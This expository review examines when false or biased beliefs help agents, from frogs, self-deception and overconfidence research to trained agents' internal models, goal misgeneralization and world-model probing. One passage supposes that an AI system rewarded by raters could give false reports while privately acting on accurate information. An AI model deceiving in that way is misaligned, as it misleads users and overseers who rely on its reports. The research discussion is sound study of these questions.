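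Unequal learning rates for good and bad outcomes can be sound reasoning when one kind of outcome is more informative and so deserves more weight. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards*, Pulcu and Browning varied how informative each kind was, and participants adjusted their learning rates. *Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning* (2025) makes a related point about outcomes that are hard to interpret. Judging them accurately requires prior beliefs, so some tendency to see what one expects may improve estimates.

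### Optimism as a reason to explore

Optimism can also offset short-sightedness. The frog must again choose between a clear pool, which yields 15 young, and a murky one, which is equally likely to yield 2 or 20. This time it can't taste the water, but it will lay ten clutches, and using the murky pool once will reveal that pool's fixed yield. A frog that plans ahead tries the murky pool first. It expects 11 young from the first clutch and 17.5 from each of the other nine, because it can then use whichever pool is better. That makes 168.5 in all, compared with 150 from the clear pool alone.

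A short-sighted frog, which considers only its next clutch, expects 11 young from the murky pool and 15 from the other, so it never tries the murky pool or learns whether it is good. If it wrongly believed the murky pool had an 80% chance of being good, it would expect 16.4 young there and would try it. This false belief would give the frog 18.5 more young on average over ten clutches, but four fewer on average if it had only one clutch left to lay.

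Programmers use this kind of optimism when they start all of an agent's estimates at the highest possible reward. The first option the agent tries eventually yields less than its estimate, so the agent turns to options it hasn't tried. Experience gradually corrects the estimates, so the agent explores mainly at the beginning and may miss a later improvement in an option it has given up.

An explicit exploration bonus can do the same work without a false belief. The agent keeps an honest average V for each option and chooses the option with the highest value of

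V + c · √(ln t / n),

where t is the number of choices it has made so far, n is how often it has tried that option, and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose that c is 1 and that after 100 choices the agent has tried one option 90 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and another ten times, with an average of 0.5. The scores are about 0.83 and 1.18, so it tries the second option again, while still estimating its value at 0.5. The bonus for a neglected option slowly grows, so the agent eventually returns to it.

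A short-sighted frog could similarly add a bonus of five young to any pool it had never used. It would try the murky pool, as the optimistic frog does, but would still expect only 11 young from it. With one clutch left, it could drop the bonus and choose the clear pool, whereas the optimistic frog would first have to correct its belief. Optimism keeps an advantage only in an agent that can't add such a bonus, for instance because it can't remember what it has tried or because its choices depend only on its estimates.

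## Self-deception and beliefs that others can observe

The fearful animal's exaggeration and the short-sighted frog's optimism help only by changing what the animal itself does, so a better rule for choosing would make either belief unnecessary. But people also respond to what they think others believe. An employer may hire an applicant who seems sure of their ability, and a rival may give way to someone who seems sure of winning. So a belief can affect its holder's success through other people's reactions as well as the holder's own choices, and those reactions need not favor accurate beliefs. Good's theorem on free evidence assumes that nobody reacts to what the holder seems to believe.

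Even if others react only weakly to a person's beliefs, a slight inaccuracy can benefit that person. Small errors usually do little harm to a person's own choices, because an act that is nearly the best yields nearly as much as the best one. The harm often grows with the square of the error, while the benefit of impressing others may grow in proportion to it. Suppose someone overrates their chance of success by x percentage points, which brings 2x units of help from others but loses x²/10 units through bad decisions. Overrating by 10 points brings 20 units and loses 10, for a net gain of 10, the largest possible. At 20 points the gain and the loss are equal, and beyond that the person would do better to be accurate.

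In this example, others respond to the belief itself. If they responded only to what the person said, a liar with accurate beliefs could collect the 20 units and lose nothing. Anyone who argues that false beliefs are useful therefore has to explain why lying would not work just as well.

### Trivers's hypothesis

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, because liars tend to give themselves away. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) give the fullest statement of the idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, where they argue that someone who believes a falsehood shows none of the signs of conscious lying, such as nervousness. A sincere speaker also avoids the mental effort of keeping the truth in mind while saying something else. If others discover the falsehood, they may punish an honest mistake less than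 a lie.

Self-deception seems to require a person to both know and not know something at the same time. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that mental processes are partly separate, so unconscious memories or attitudes can differ from conscious ones. People can also deceive themselves without ever learning the truth, for instance by ending a search while the evidence still looks favourable.

The article appeared with commentaries, some of them critical. In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, Pinker (2011) accepts that self-deception can be useful when an audience is trying to detect lies, but not when its only purpose is to motivate the person, because changing the rule for when to act would motivate them just as well. Pinker adds that self-deception requires an accurate representation alongside the false one, so a mere error does not qualify.

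Harnad (2011), in *Deceiving ourselves about self-deception*, asks why an unconscious survival machine would misinform itself. One possible answer is that a machine whose movements revealed its internal state to rivals could gain from holding false information, whether or not it was conscious. McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, object that the theory ignores the moral discomfort of deceiving people and the question of why listeners would find self-deceivers credible. They also point out that what self-deceivers say differs from what they think. Someone who keeps insisting that their marriage is happy may be trying and failing to convince themselves.

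In Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, the psychologist Hugo Mercier says he thinks that overconfidence may backfire in the long run and that the term "self-deception" is misleading because no part of a person deliberately fools another. *Reflections on self-deception*, the reply by von Hippel and Trivers (2011) to their commentators, lists ten major questions the commentators raised, including whether self-deception needs two representations.

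Another difficulty is that people are poor at detecting lies. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, note that participants in laboratory studies do only slightly better than chance. If listeners can hardly tell a lie from a sincere error, sincerity brings little advantage. However, Schwardmann and van der Weele suggest that these studies may underestimate people's ability to detect lies, since outside the laboratory people try to deceive spouses, recruiters and loan officers.

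### People paid to persuade

*Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, 2017) tested whether a motive to persuade changes how people gather information. According to Scientific American, 306 online participants watched as many short videos of a man called Mark as they liked, then wrote about him. Some would earn a bonus for making him seem likeable, others for making him seem unlikeable, and the rest just gave their impression. Those paid to praise Mark stopped watching sooner if the early videos showed him behaving well rather than badly. They came to like him more, and other participants found their essays more convincing.

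Stopping early was sensible, because these writers had to praise Mark whatever they learned. Their mistake was treating a one-sided sample as a fair one. The benefit can't have come from hiding nervousness, since the readers never saw or heard the writers. More likely, people who like Mark write better arguments in his favour.

Soldà and colleagues (2020) found a similar sequence with people's beliefs about themselves. Participants overestimated their performance on a test more often if they expected to have to persuade others that they had done well. When they could learn more about their results, they searched in ways that brought flattering feedback, and the added confidence made them more persuasive.

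Schwardmann and van der Weele tested the hypothesis in face-to-face interactions. In their main experiment, 288 people took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers" that they had scored in the top two of their group. Everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, and more accurate estimates were more likely to win a small prize. The average true chance was 50%. Those who had been told about the €15 gave an average estimate of 62.0%, and the others gave 57.8%.

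This difference was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out one very unconfident person. However, a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%. The prize for accuracy was only €3, and under the rules, someone who overstated their chance by four percentage points would lose about a quarter of a cent on average. The participants therefore had very little reason to resist a flattering belief or to report their beliefs exactly.

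To find out whether confidence persuades, the researchers gave each contestant a hint about their result that was right three times out of four. Chance therefore made some contestants more confident than others with equally good results. Each contestant then sat opposite four employers in turn and stated, in a single sentence, their chance of being in the top two. Each extra point of private confidence raised the employers' estimates by about 0.32 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). The effect was nearly as large after the researchers allowed for the stated number, so employers were also responding to something in the contestant's manner.

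Together, the two results imply a small benefit, with an extra 4.2 points of confidence raising an employer's estimate by about 1.3 points. In some sessions, employers first received a three-minute lesson in spotting lies. These employers seemed to judge contestants by their true performance rather than their confidence, but a fault in how the experiment assigned the hints makes this result hard to interpret.

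### Debaters who argue a side chosen at random

Outside the laboratory, people often argue for what they already believe, which makes it hard to tell whether arguing changed their minds. Debating competitions avoid this problem because the organisers choose each speaker's side at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The debaters had fifteen minutes to prepare, then answered questions just before speaking.

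By then, the two sides disagreed about the facts. Debaters who had to defend the proposal rated statements that helped it as about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than debaters who had to oppose it did. The two sides also differed by about 6 points on how likely the proposal's defenders were to win the same debate in other rooms. Hearing both sides for an hour did not clearly reduce either gap, and much of the disagreement about the facts remained the next day. The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies.

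Accuracy mattered more here than in the intelligence-test experiment. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 for some questions had no clear effect on the bias. When the prize was €50, debaters' expected winnings were about €2 lower than those of the judges, who answered the same questions but had no side to defend. More experienced debaters were about half as biased about facts as less experienced ones, but just as biased about which side would win.

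The evidence that debaters' bias toward their assigned side helped them win is weak. Debaters whose beliefs fit their side received slightly higher scores, but the relationship was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The judges also knew that sides were assigned at random, so speakers had little reason to hide what they really thought. Their beliefs still shifted toward their side, which suggests that self-persuasion may be a by-product of searching for arguments. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. Schwardmann and colleagues accept that their experiment cannot show whether self-persuasion is a by-product or a strategy.

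In *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People* (2024), Zhang and Rand designed a more direct test, comparing people paid to persuade others about a social issue with people paid only to summarise the arguments for one side. If summarising changes beliefs as much as persuading does, the change doesn't require a motive to deceive. They state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 article, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*.

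### Overconfidence in contests

Overconfidence might also help in a struggle over food, territory or money. In 2011 Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published a model in which two agents can each claim a prize worth r. If only one agent claims it, it gets the prize without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the prize. If neither claims it, neither gets anything. Each agent claims the prize if it thinks it is stronger than its rival, but agents misjudge their rivals' strength. An overconfident agent also overestimates its own strength by a fixed amount.

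Suppose the prize is worth 2 and a fight lowers each side's payoff by 1. Agents judge a rival to be 2 units stronger or 2 units weaker than it is, with equal probability. The true difference in strength is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. An overconfident agent overrates its own strength by 2 units. The table gives each type's average payoff.

| | Against an unbiased rival | Against an overconfident rival |
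|---|---|---|
| Unbiased agent | 0.900 | 0.775 |
| Overconfident agent | 0.925 | 0.800 |

The overconfident agent does better against either type of rival, so overconfidence spreads. Once everyone is overconfident, the average payoff has fallen from 0.9 to 0.8, because agents fight more often over the same prizes.

Overconfidence changes an agent's decision in two kinds of contest. Sometimes the agent is slightly stronger but would have held back because it overrated its rival. If it claims the prize, an unbiased rival fights half the time, so the claim brings r − c/2 on average. At other times the agent is clearly weaker, and claiming leads to a fight that it loses, at a cost of c. For a small bias, the two cases are about equally common, so overconfidence can spread among unbiased agents if r − c/2 is greater than c, or

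r > 3c/2.

With a prize of 1.2 instead of 2, the unbiased agent would do better. In this example, selection stops increasing the bias once the bias is as large as the typical error in judging rivals, so agents that judge their rivals less accurately end up more overconfident.

The rivals in this model never observe each other's confidence. Overconfidence helps because it makes up for a poor rule, which is to claim the prize only when one seems stronger. An agent that judged its own strength correctly, but claimed the prize whenever its rival seemed less than 2 units stronger, would make the same choices as the overconfident agent and get the same payoffs. As with the fearful animal, the false belief is useful only to an agent that can't change its rule.

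### Misperceived payoffs and cooperation

False beliefs about payoffs can also support cooperation. *Evolving useful delusions* (Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz, 2014) simulates agents playing the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets V, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets U, which is less than 0.

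The 500 agents each had three neighbours. Every agent inherited beliefs about the payoffs U and V, learned from experience how often others cooperated, and chose the act that seemed best given those beliefs. When an agent died, the true payoffs determined whose offspring replaced it. In a mild dilemma (U = −0.3, V = 1.3), no agents ended up with a correct picture of the game, and most believed the payoffs made cooperation the only sensible choice. In a harsher dilemma (U = −0.9, V = 1.9), most agents came to see the game roughly as it was, and defected.

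If an agent in the mild dilemma expects its partner to cooperate half the time, cooperating is actually worth ½ · 1 + ½ · (−0.3) = 0.35 and defecting is worth ½ · 1.3 = 0.65. If the agent wrongly believes that V is 0.5, defecting seems worth only 0.25, so it cooperates. It would earn more in the short run if it knew the true payoffs and defected against its neighbours. But offspring settle next to their parents, so cooperators tend to live near other cooperators and defectors near other defectors. Kaznatcheev and colleagues note that cooperation would not emerge without this local structure.

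The agents observe only one another's acts, not their beliefs. An agent that knew the true payoffs but cared about its neighbours' success could cooperate just as often and do equally well. Kaznatcheev and colleagues gave their agents no such concern, so false beliefs about the payoffs had to produce the cooperation instead. The simulation supports Hoffman's view that selection can favour misrepresentation, but only for agents with few other ways to adjust their behaviour.

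### A visible bias as a commitment

A false belief can have more effect when others can see it, because they can react to it. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) analyses games in which each player may have a distorted view of what the other will do, and chooses the best act given that view. The distortions are in equilibrium if neither player could do better with a different distortion, once the other player had reacted to the change.

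Suppose two shops sell similar goods. The number of units each sells is 10 minus its own price plus the other shop's price. Each shop earns its price multiplied by its sales, so its best price is half the sum of 10 and the other shop's price. If both owners have accurate beliefs, both charge 10 and earn 100. If the owner of shop A is instead convinced that shop B will charge 20, she charges 15. If B's owner sees that she won't change her mind, his best reply is to charge 12.5.

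| Shop A's owner | A's price | B's price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has accurate beliefs | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Has a false belief that B's owner can see | 15 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 156.3 |
| Has a false belief that B's owner can't see | 15 | 10 | 75 | 150 |
| Pretends to have the false belief, and B's owner is taken in | 11.25 | 12.5 | 126.6 | 109.4 |

A's owner is wrong about B's price, but she earns more than she would with accurate beliefs. Her error commits her to a high price, and B's owner responds by raising his. If he couldn't see her error, he would keep charging 10 and the error would lower her profit. Heller and Winter therefore require that players act on their biased beliefs, and that others know about the biases and respond to them. They suggest that people can make a bias credible by reading only partisan news, following an ideology passionately, or having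 a personality trait such as naivety.

Heller and Winter prove that when each player wants to do more of something if the other does, as the shops do with prices, equilibrium biases are wishful thinking. Each player expects the other to act at least as favourably as the other really does. Wishful thinking also arises when firms choose how much to produce. A firm that expects its rival to hold back produces more, and a rival who can see that expectation does hold back. The biases are pessimistic in a less common type of game, where one player wants to match the other's moves and the other wants to offset them. If one of the players has an act that is best whatever the other does, biased beliefs don't change the outcome.

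### Positive illusions

In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) ask whether evolution has produced any false beliefs because of their benefits. They separate misbeliefs caused by a breakdown, such as delusions after brain damage, from those that arise when the mind works normally. Most of the latter come from limits in the mind's design. A straight stick looks bent in water because the visual system doesn't correct for refraction, much as a cheap watch loses a minute a day without being broken. The remaining possibility is a misbelief that is a design feature, one that evolved because it was beneficial.

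A misbelief counts as adaptive only if it was systematically useful in the evolutionary past, and not just a lucky mistake. It must be a real belief and not only a cautious way of acting, which excludes an animal that runs from a danger it knows is only 2% likely. It must also be useful in itself, and not a side effect of something else useful. A car mirror that makes other cars look farther away fails this last test because its purpose is to give a wider view, and the distortion is an unavoidable by-product.

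McKay and Dennett conclude that only positive illusions, of the candidates they examine, meet the criteria. These are moderately inflated views of one's own qualities, control over events and prospects. Part of their evidence is that people with HIV who had unrealistically hopeful expectations tended to live longer. In *It is likely misbelief never has a function*, Millikan (2010) questions whether even positive illusions meet the criteria.

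Later evidence supports some benefits of positive illusions, but does not clearly show that the benefits depend on the beliefs being false. In 2019 Michael Dufner and colleagues combined results from 299 samples and found that people who overrated themselves tended to be more satisfied and less depressed. They also made a better impression on strangers, but not on people who had known them for a long time. In the same year, Sarah Humberg and colleagues compared people's ratings of their own reasoning and vocabulary with their test results. Most measures of well-being and social success depended mainly on how highly people rated themselves, whether or not the rating was accurate. A very able person can therefore get the benefit from an accurate self-rating, although a less able person might need an illusion. Neither study measured effects on reproduction.

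One well-known argument for positive illusions has become much weaker. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to judge how much control pressing a button gave them over a light. Students without depression sometimes overestimated their control, while depressed students were more accurate. This "depressive realism" suggested that illusions are part of a healthy mind, and Heller and Winter cite research on it as evidence that healthy people distort their beliefs for strategic reasons. But when Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues repeated the test in 2022 with about 380 online workers and students, they found no relationship between depression and either illusions of control or overconfidence. Healthy people may still have illusions, but this result gives no reason to think that losing them causes depression.

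### Keeping an accurate belief and showing a false one

The owner of shop A earns most when she only pretends to expect a price of 20. B's owner charges 12.5, and she then undercuts him at 11.25. But if he knew that she could pretend so well, he would ignore her display and charge 10, and both would earn 100 again. A false belief is therefore more useful than a false display only if others can tell them apart, or if faking takes too much effort to be worthwhile. In the models of contests and cooperation, others don't need to observe beliefs, but a different rule or different desires would have the same effect as the false belief.

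The false belief must also do little harm to the holder's other choices. If A's owner relied on her belief about B's prices when deciding how much to offer B's owner for his shop, she might lose far more than the 12.5 she had gained. The separation between conscious and unconscious processes that von Hippel and Trivers describe might reduce this danger, because a person could sincerely express a false belief while accurate information still guided some of their choices. The experiments with test-takers and debaters measured only the beliefs that people stated, so they don't show whether this happens.

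An audience can also learn to correct for overconfidence. McKay and Dennett imagine an alarm clock that secretly sets itself ten minutes fast to help its owner get up. The trick stops working once the owner finds out. Similarly, employers who know that applicants usually overrate themselves by 5 points can subtract 5 from every estimate. Overconfident applicants then gain nothing, but an accurate applicant looks 5 points worse than they are. Selection could therefore keep favouring overconfidence even when overconfidence no longer misleads anyone.

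Whether an agent can hold accurate beliefs while reporting false ones depends on how much of its internal state others can observe. People may find this difficult because their faces and voices can give them away, and because lying takes effort. An agent that showed no such signs, perhaps an AI system rewarded for saying what its raters like, could give false reports while still using accurate information to guide its other actions. If observers could examine that information directly, a false report would no longer be enough to mislead them.

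## Trained agents that learn only what their training tested

An AI system can give false reports while acting on accurate information only if its training produced accurate information. Training on reward strengthens whatever leads to good choices in the training situations, so it can produce an internal model that is useful for planning but describes the world poorly. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a model need not reproduce every detail of reality, only the properties relevant to its purpose.

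### Models that only have to get values right

Suppose a stream carries a frog to one of three pools. The frog has a 45% chance of reaching the pool at salt level 1, where no eggs survive, a 10% chance of reaching the one at level 3, which yields 10 young, and a 45% chance of reaching the one at level 6, which yields 20. The ride is worth 10 young on average. A second frog wrongly expects the stream to take it to level 3 every time, so it also values the ride at 10. The two frogs will always agree on whether to take the stream, although the second is wrong about its destination 90% of the time.

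Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call such models value equivalent. Their definition uses a standard step in planning, the Bellman update, which calculates the value of a state s from the values v of the states that might follow it:

(Tv)(s) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a) · [r + γ · v(s′)].

The sum runs over actions a and next states s′, and π is the policy. The model supplies the probabilities P and the reward r, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if this calculation gives the same result with either model for every policy and function in those sets.

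A second goal can expose the frog's error. If the three pools offer 20, 16 and 0 units of food, the ride is worth 10.6 units on average, but the second frog expects 16. Only the true probabilities give the right average for both young and food, because the three probabilities must also add up to 1. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only the true one is left, if the agent can represent it.

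That may take many value functions. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, a full model contains 1,900 independent probabilities. If an agent needs correct values for every action but only for ten independent value functions, up to 1,000 of those probabilities can remain undetermined, according to Grimm and colleagues' formula.

So far the second frog's model works only as well as the truth. It works better if a frog can remember only one destination for each route. Such a frog would predict most accurately by remembering level 1 or level 6, but it would then value the ride at 0 or 20, when the ride is worth 10. A frog that remembered level 6 would pass up a nearby pool worth 12 young to take the ride, and one that remembered level 1 would settle for a pool worth 8. A frog that remembered level 3, the least likely destination, would choose correctly both times. For an agent with so little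 memory and only one goal, the false model is a useful fiction. Grimm and colleagues prove something similar about trained agents. The most probable model that an agent can represent may give wrong values even when another model it can represent gives exactly the right ones.

### What MuZero's model predicts

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). It reached superhuman strength at the three board games without a built-in simulator of their rules. One part of MuZero turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. A second part predicts the reward and the next list from that list and a possible action. A third estimates from each list how well the game will go and which actions look promising. MuZero chooses its moves by using these predictions to search through possible sequences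 of actions.

Training corrects MuZero's predicted rewards, values and action preferences. It never requires MuZero to reconstruct what it observed, so its internal lists of numbers need not contain enough information to redraw the screen. The agent can learn whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate.

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how accurate such models are. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward each model predicted for a series of actions with the true total. For the agent's usual behaviour, the predictions were almost exact over short series, but the errors grew as the series lengthened to five or ten steps. The errors were also larger for series the agent was unlikely to choose. In the first two tasks, the predictions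 of models from early in training were badly wrong for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

These errors limit what planning can achieve. MuZero's search normally concentrates on actions it learned to favour in training. When He and colleagues made the search treat all actions alike, planning with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. In the pole task it worked somewhat, but much less well than planning with the true rules. They conclude that MuZero's learned preferences both save time and keep the search where the model is accurate. The model is therefore not even value equivalent in general. This is consistent with the theorems about competence at many goals, since each of these agents had only one goal.

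### Learning from one's own actions

An agent that acts while it learns influences which evidence it sees. In *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) studied this with a simulated bacterium looking for the source of a chemical. The bacterium senses whether the concentration rises or falls in the direction it is facing, and can then run forward or tumble, which turns it in a random direction. It has to learn how each action affects what it will sense next.

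The researchers compared bacteria that chose their actions during learning to reach high concentrations, to gain information, for both reasons, or at random. They trained 300 models with each method for each length of training. In the test, every bacterium started 400 units from the source and chose its actions for both reasons, however it had been trained.

Bacteria that had also learned by the mixed method needed the least training to find the source, but their models were less accurate overall than those of bacteria that had sought only information or acted at random. They had spent most of their time running up the gradient, so they had learned little about anything else.

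Tschantz and colleagues conclude that such models support successful behaviour because of their inaccuracy, not merely despite it. Their results support a weaker claim, that an agent with limited time does well to learn first what it needs most. After more training, the accurate models also guided bacteria to the source. The stronger claim relies partly on their theory, which treats an agent's goals as beliefs that good conditions are likely. The bacterium "believes" that it will usually sense a rising concentration, which is false until the bacterium acts to make it true. But this belief functions as a desire, so its falsity is little indication of how accurate the bacterium's information is.

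Training bacteria only to pursue the goal produced false beliefs that hurt their performance. After 4,000 steps of learning, 36% of the bacteria that had sought only high concentrations could not approach the source at all, and extending the training to 10,000 steps did not help. The researchers examined one of the failed models and found that the bacterium expected tumbling to keep it on a rising gradient more reliably than running would. It therefore always tumbled and never collected the evidence that would have corrected this belief. Yet the bacteria trained this way were the best of the four groups at predicting the results of actions they chose themselves. An agent can thus predict its own experience accurately because it avoids the situations in which its model would fail.

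### When two cues agree in training

A shortcut is a cue or rule that earns reward in training without tracking the feature it appears to track. Shortcuts arise when two features always occur together in training, because a rule that follows either one earns the same reward. The agent tends to learn whichever feature is easier to detect or gives more frequent feedback. Observers can tell which one it learned only when one feature occurs without the other.

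In 2019 Pim de Haan and colleagues described a version of this problem, which they called causal confusion, in programs that learn by imitation. In one example, a network learns to drive by copying recordings of a person, and the dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Someone who is braking now will probably still be braking a moment later, so the light predicts the driver's next action very well. A network that relies on the light will copy the recordings almost perfectly, but when it controls the car it may not brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until it brakes. A network trained without the dashboard in view would have to learn from the road and could drive better. In experiments with simulated tasks, showing the network the expert's previous action often made it perform worse. Good's theorem does not apply here, because the network is wrong about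 how the evidence arises.

Reward-trained agents can make a similar substitution. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

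An agent's score alone can hide the fact that it learned only what its training tested. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin could be anywhere. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because coins often lie along the route. The standard agent did not seek out the coin, and after passing it, kept moving to the right.

A little variety in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it. Agents in a maze needed more variety. They kept heading for the top right-hand corner, where they had always found cheese, until training had spread the cheese over quite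 a large area.

Different parts of one agent can also learn different shortcuts. Besides its policy, the CoinRun agent had a separate estimate of how much reward to expect. The estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible, so it had learned to associate reward with the wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through, because its policy had learned to go right even when that led away from the place where its estimate was highest.

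### An inaccurate model or an unintended goal

Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent that loses its skills in a new environment from one that keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal. The network that relies on the brake light has an inaccurate model, because it treats an effect of braking as a cause. The bacterium that always tumbled also had an inaccurate model, though its goal was the intended one. The CoinRun agent is the standard example of an unintended goal, since it kept its skills at avoiding enemies and jumping over gaps but used them for the wrong goal.

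The agent's behaviour does not fully show what it wants or believes, just as Paul's escape from the tiger does not show what he believes. An agent might run to the end because it wanted to get there, because it wanted the coin and was convinced that coins are always at the end, or because it failed to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. Its skill at dodging obstacles does not prove that it has an accurate model either, since well-trained reactions might be enough.

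Langosco and colleagues found clearer evidence of an unintended goal in another experiment. Their agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest. It could recognise and use both objects correctly, so ignorance of how the world works is a less likely explanation.

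Training sometimes does not determine what would count as a mistake. In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow line. When it was then offered a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training had never distinguished colour from shape, though a designer who cared about lines would call this a failure.

### Evidence of internal models

Researchers can learn more by examining a network's internal activity. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and it learned to predict legal next moves without ever being shown a board. They then trained a small separate program, called a probe, to work out the state of the board from the network's activity. The probe misjudged 1.7% of the squares, compared with 26.2% with an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different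 board, the network's predictions changed to match that board, so the network was using this information.

Training on reward can also lead to planning. Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned from reward, without a built-in model of the game. Using probes, the researchers found that it represented, for each square, the direction from which it would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The agent formed these plans before carrying them out, and editing them changed its route. Unlike CoinRun with a fixed coin, Sokoban has no single direction that always leads to success.

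### Valid routes from an unreliable map

The Othello network's legal moves are weaker evidence of an internal board than they seem. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different positions may also allow the same next moves, and their legal moves may begin to differ only many moves later.

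Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. They trained networks on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. Depending on the network, the routes were shortest routes, slightly varied shortest routes or random walks. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

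One test used two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. A network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after either route. The average scores, out of 1, were 0.10 for the network trained on shortest routes, 0.05 for the one trained on varied routes and 0.50 for the one trained on random walks. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the networks' turns. When they replaced 1% of the turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to about two thirds for the network trained on shortest routes. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 74% of the time when random turns replaced three quarters of its choices.

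The researchers found a similar contrast in Othello. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced it to make unusual moves. One trained on artificial games, which include many moves no expert would make, kept playing almost perfectly. The two networks had scored about equally on earlier tests.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, and the result contained streets with impossible directions. When they instead used correct routes with random mistakes added at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

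Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reach a different conclusion about that network in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from its internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. In a set of 200 cases where they edited this activity to move the taxi's represented position, the network chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they substituted random intersections.

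Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network has a good map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position on it. The network represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity, which can interfere with one another. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 from its destination, a situation that made up 0.1% of training and 5.4% of the test. When they continually strengthened the signal for the taxi's true position, success on difficult detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of the position therefore explains some of the network's failures, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed after this correction.

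The network represents intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways, so many of its confusions do no harm. Early in training, it mainly distinguishes between these groups of intersections, much like the frog that can only tell good pools from bad ones. It learns to distinguish individual intersections later, as training continues to reward finer distinctions.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

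Another test is whether a network can apply what it has learned to a new question. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the movements of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it further to estimate the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for formulas that summarised its estimates.

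Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One of them was cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which leaves out the distance and the second mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

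The same study found that Othello networks, when trained further to output the whole board, often got it wrong. But the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. The networks had retained enough information about the board for their original task.

The network could have predicted orbits without using any law of gravity, so its failure with gravity does not mean that its predictions rested on a false one. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses long before Newton explained why. The simulated planets also move in ellipses, and *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can continue an ellipse without calculating any force. The original network had treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues first replaced these symbols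 with ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

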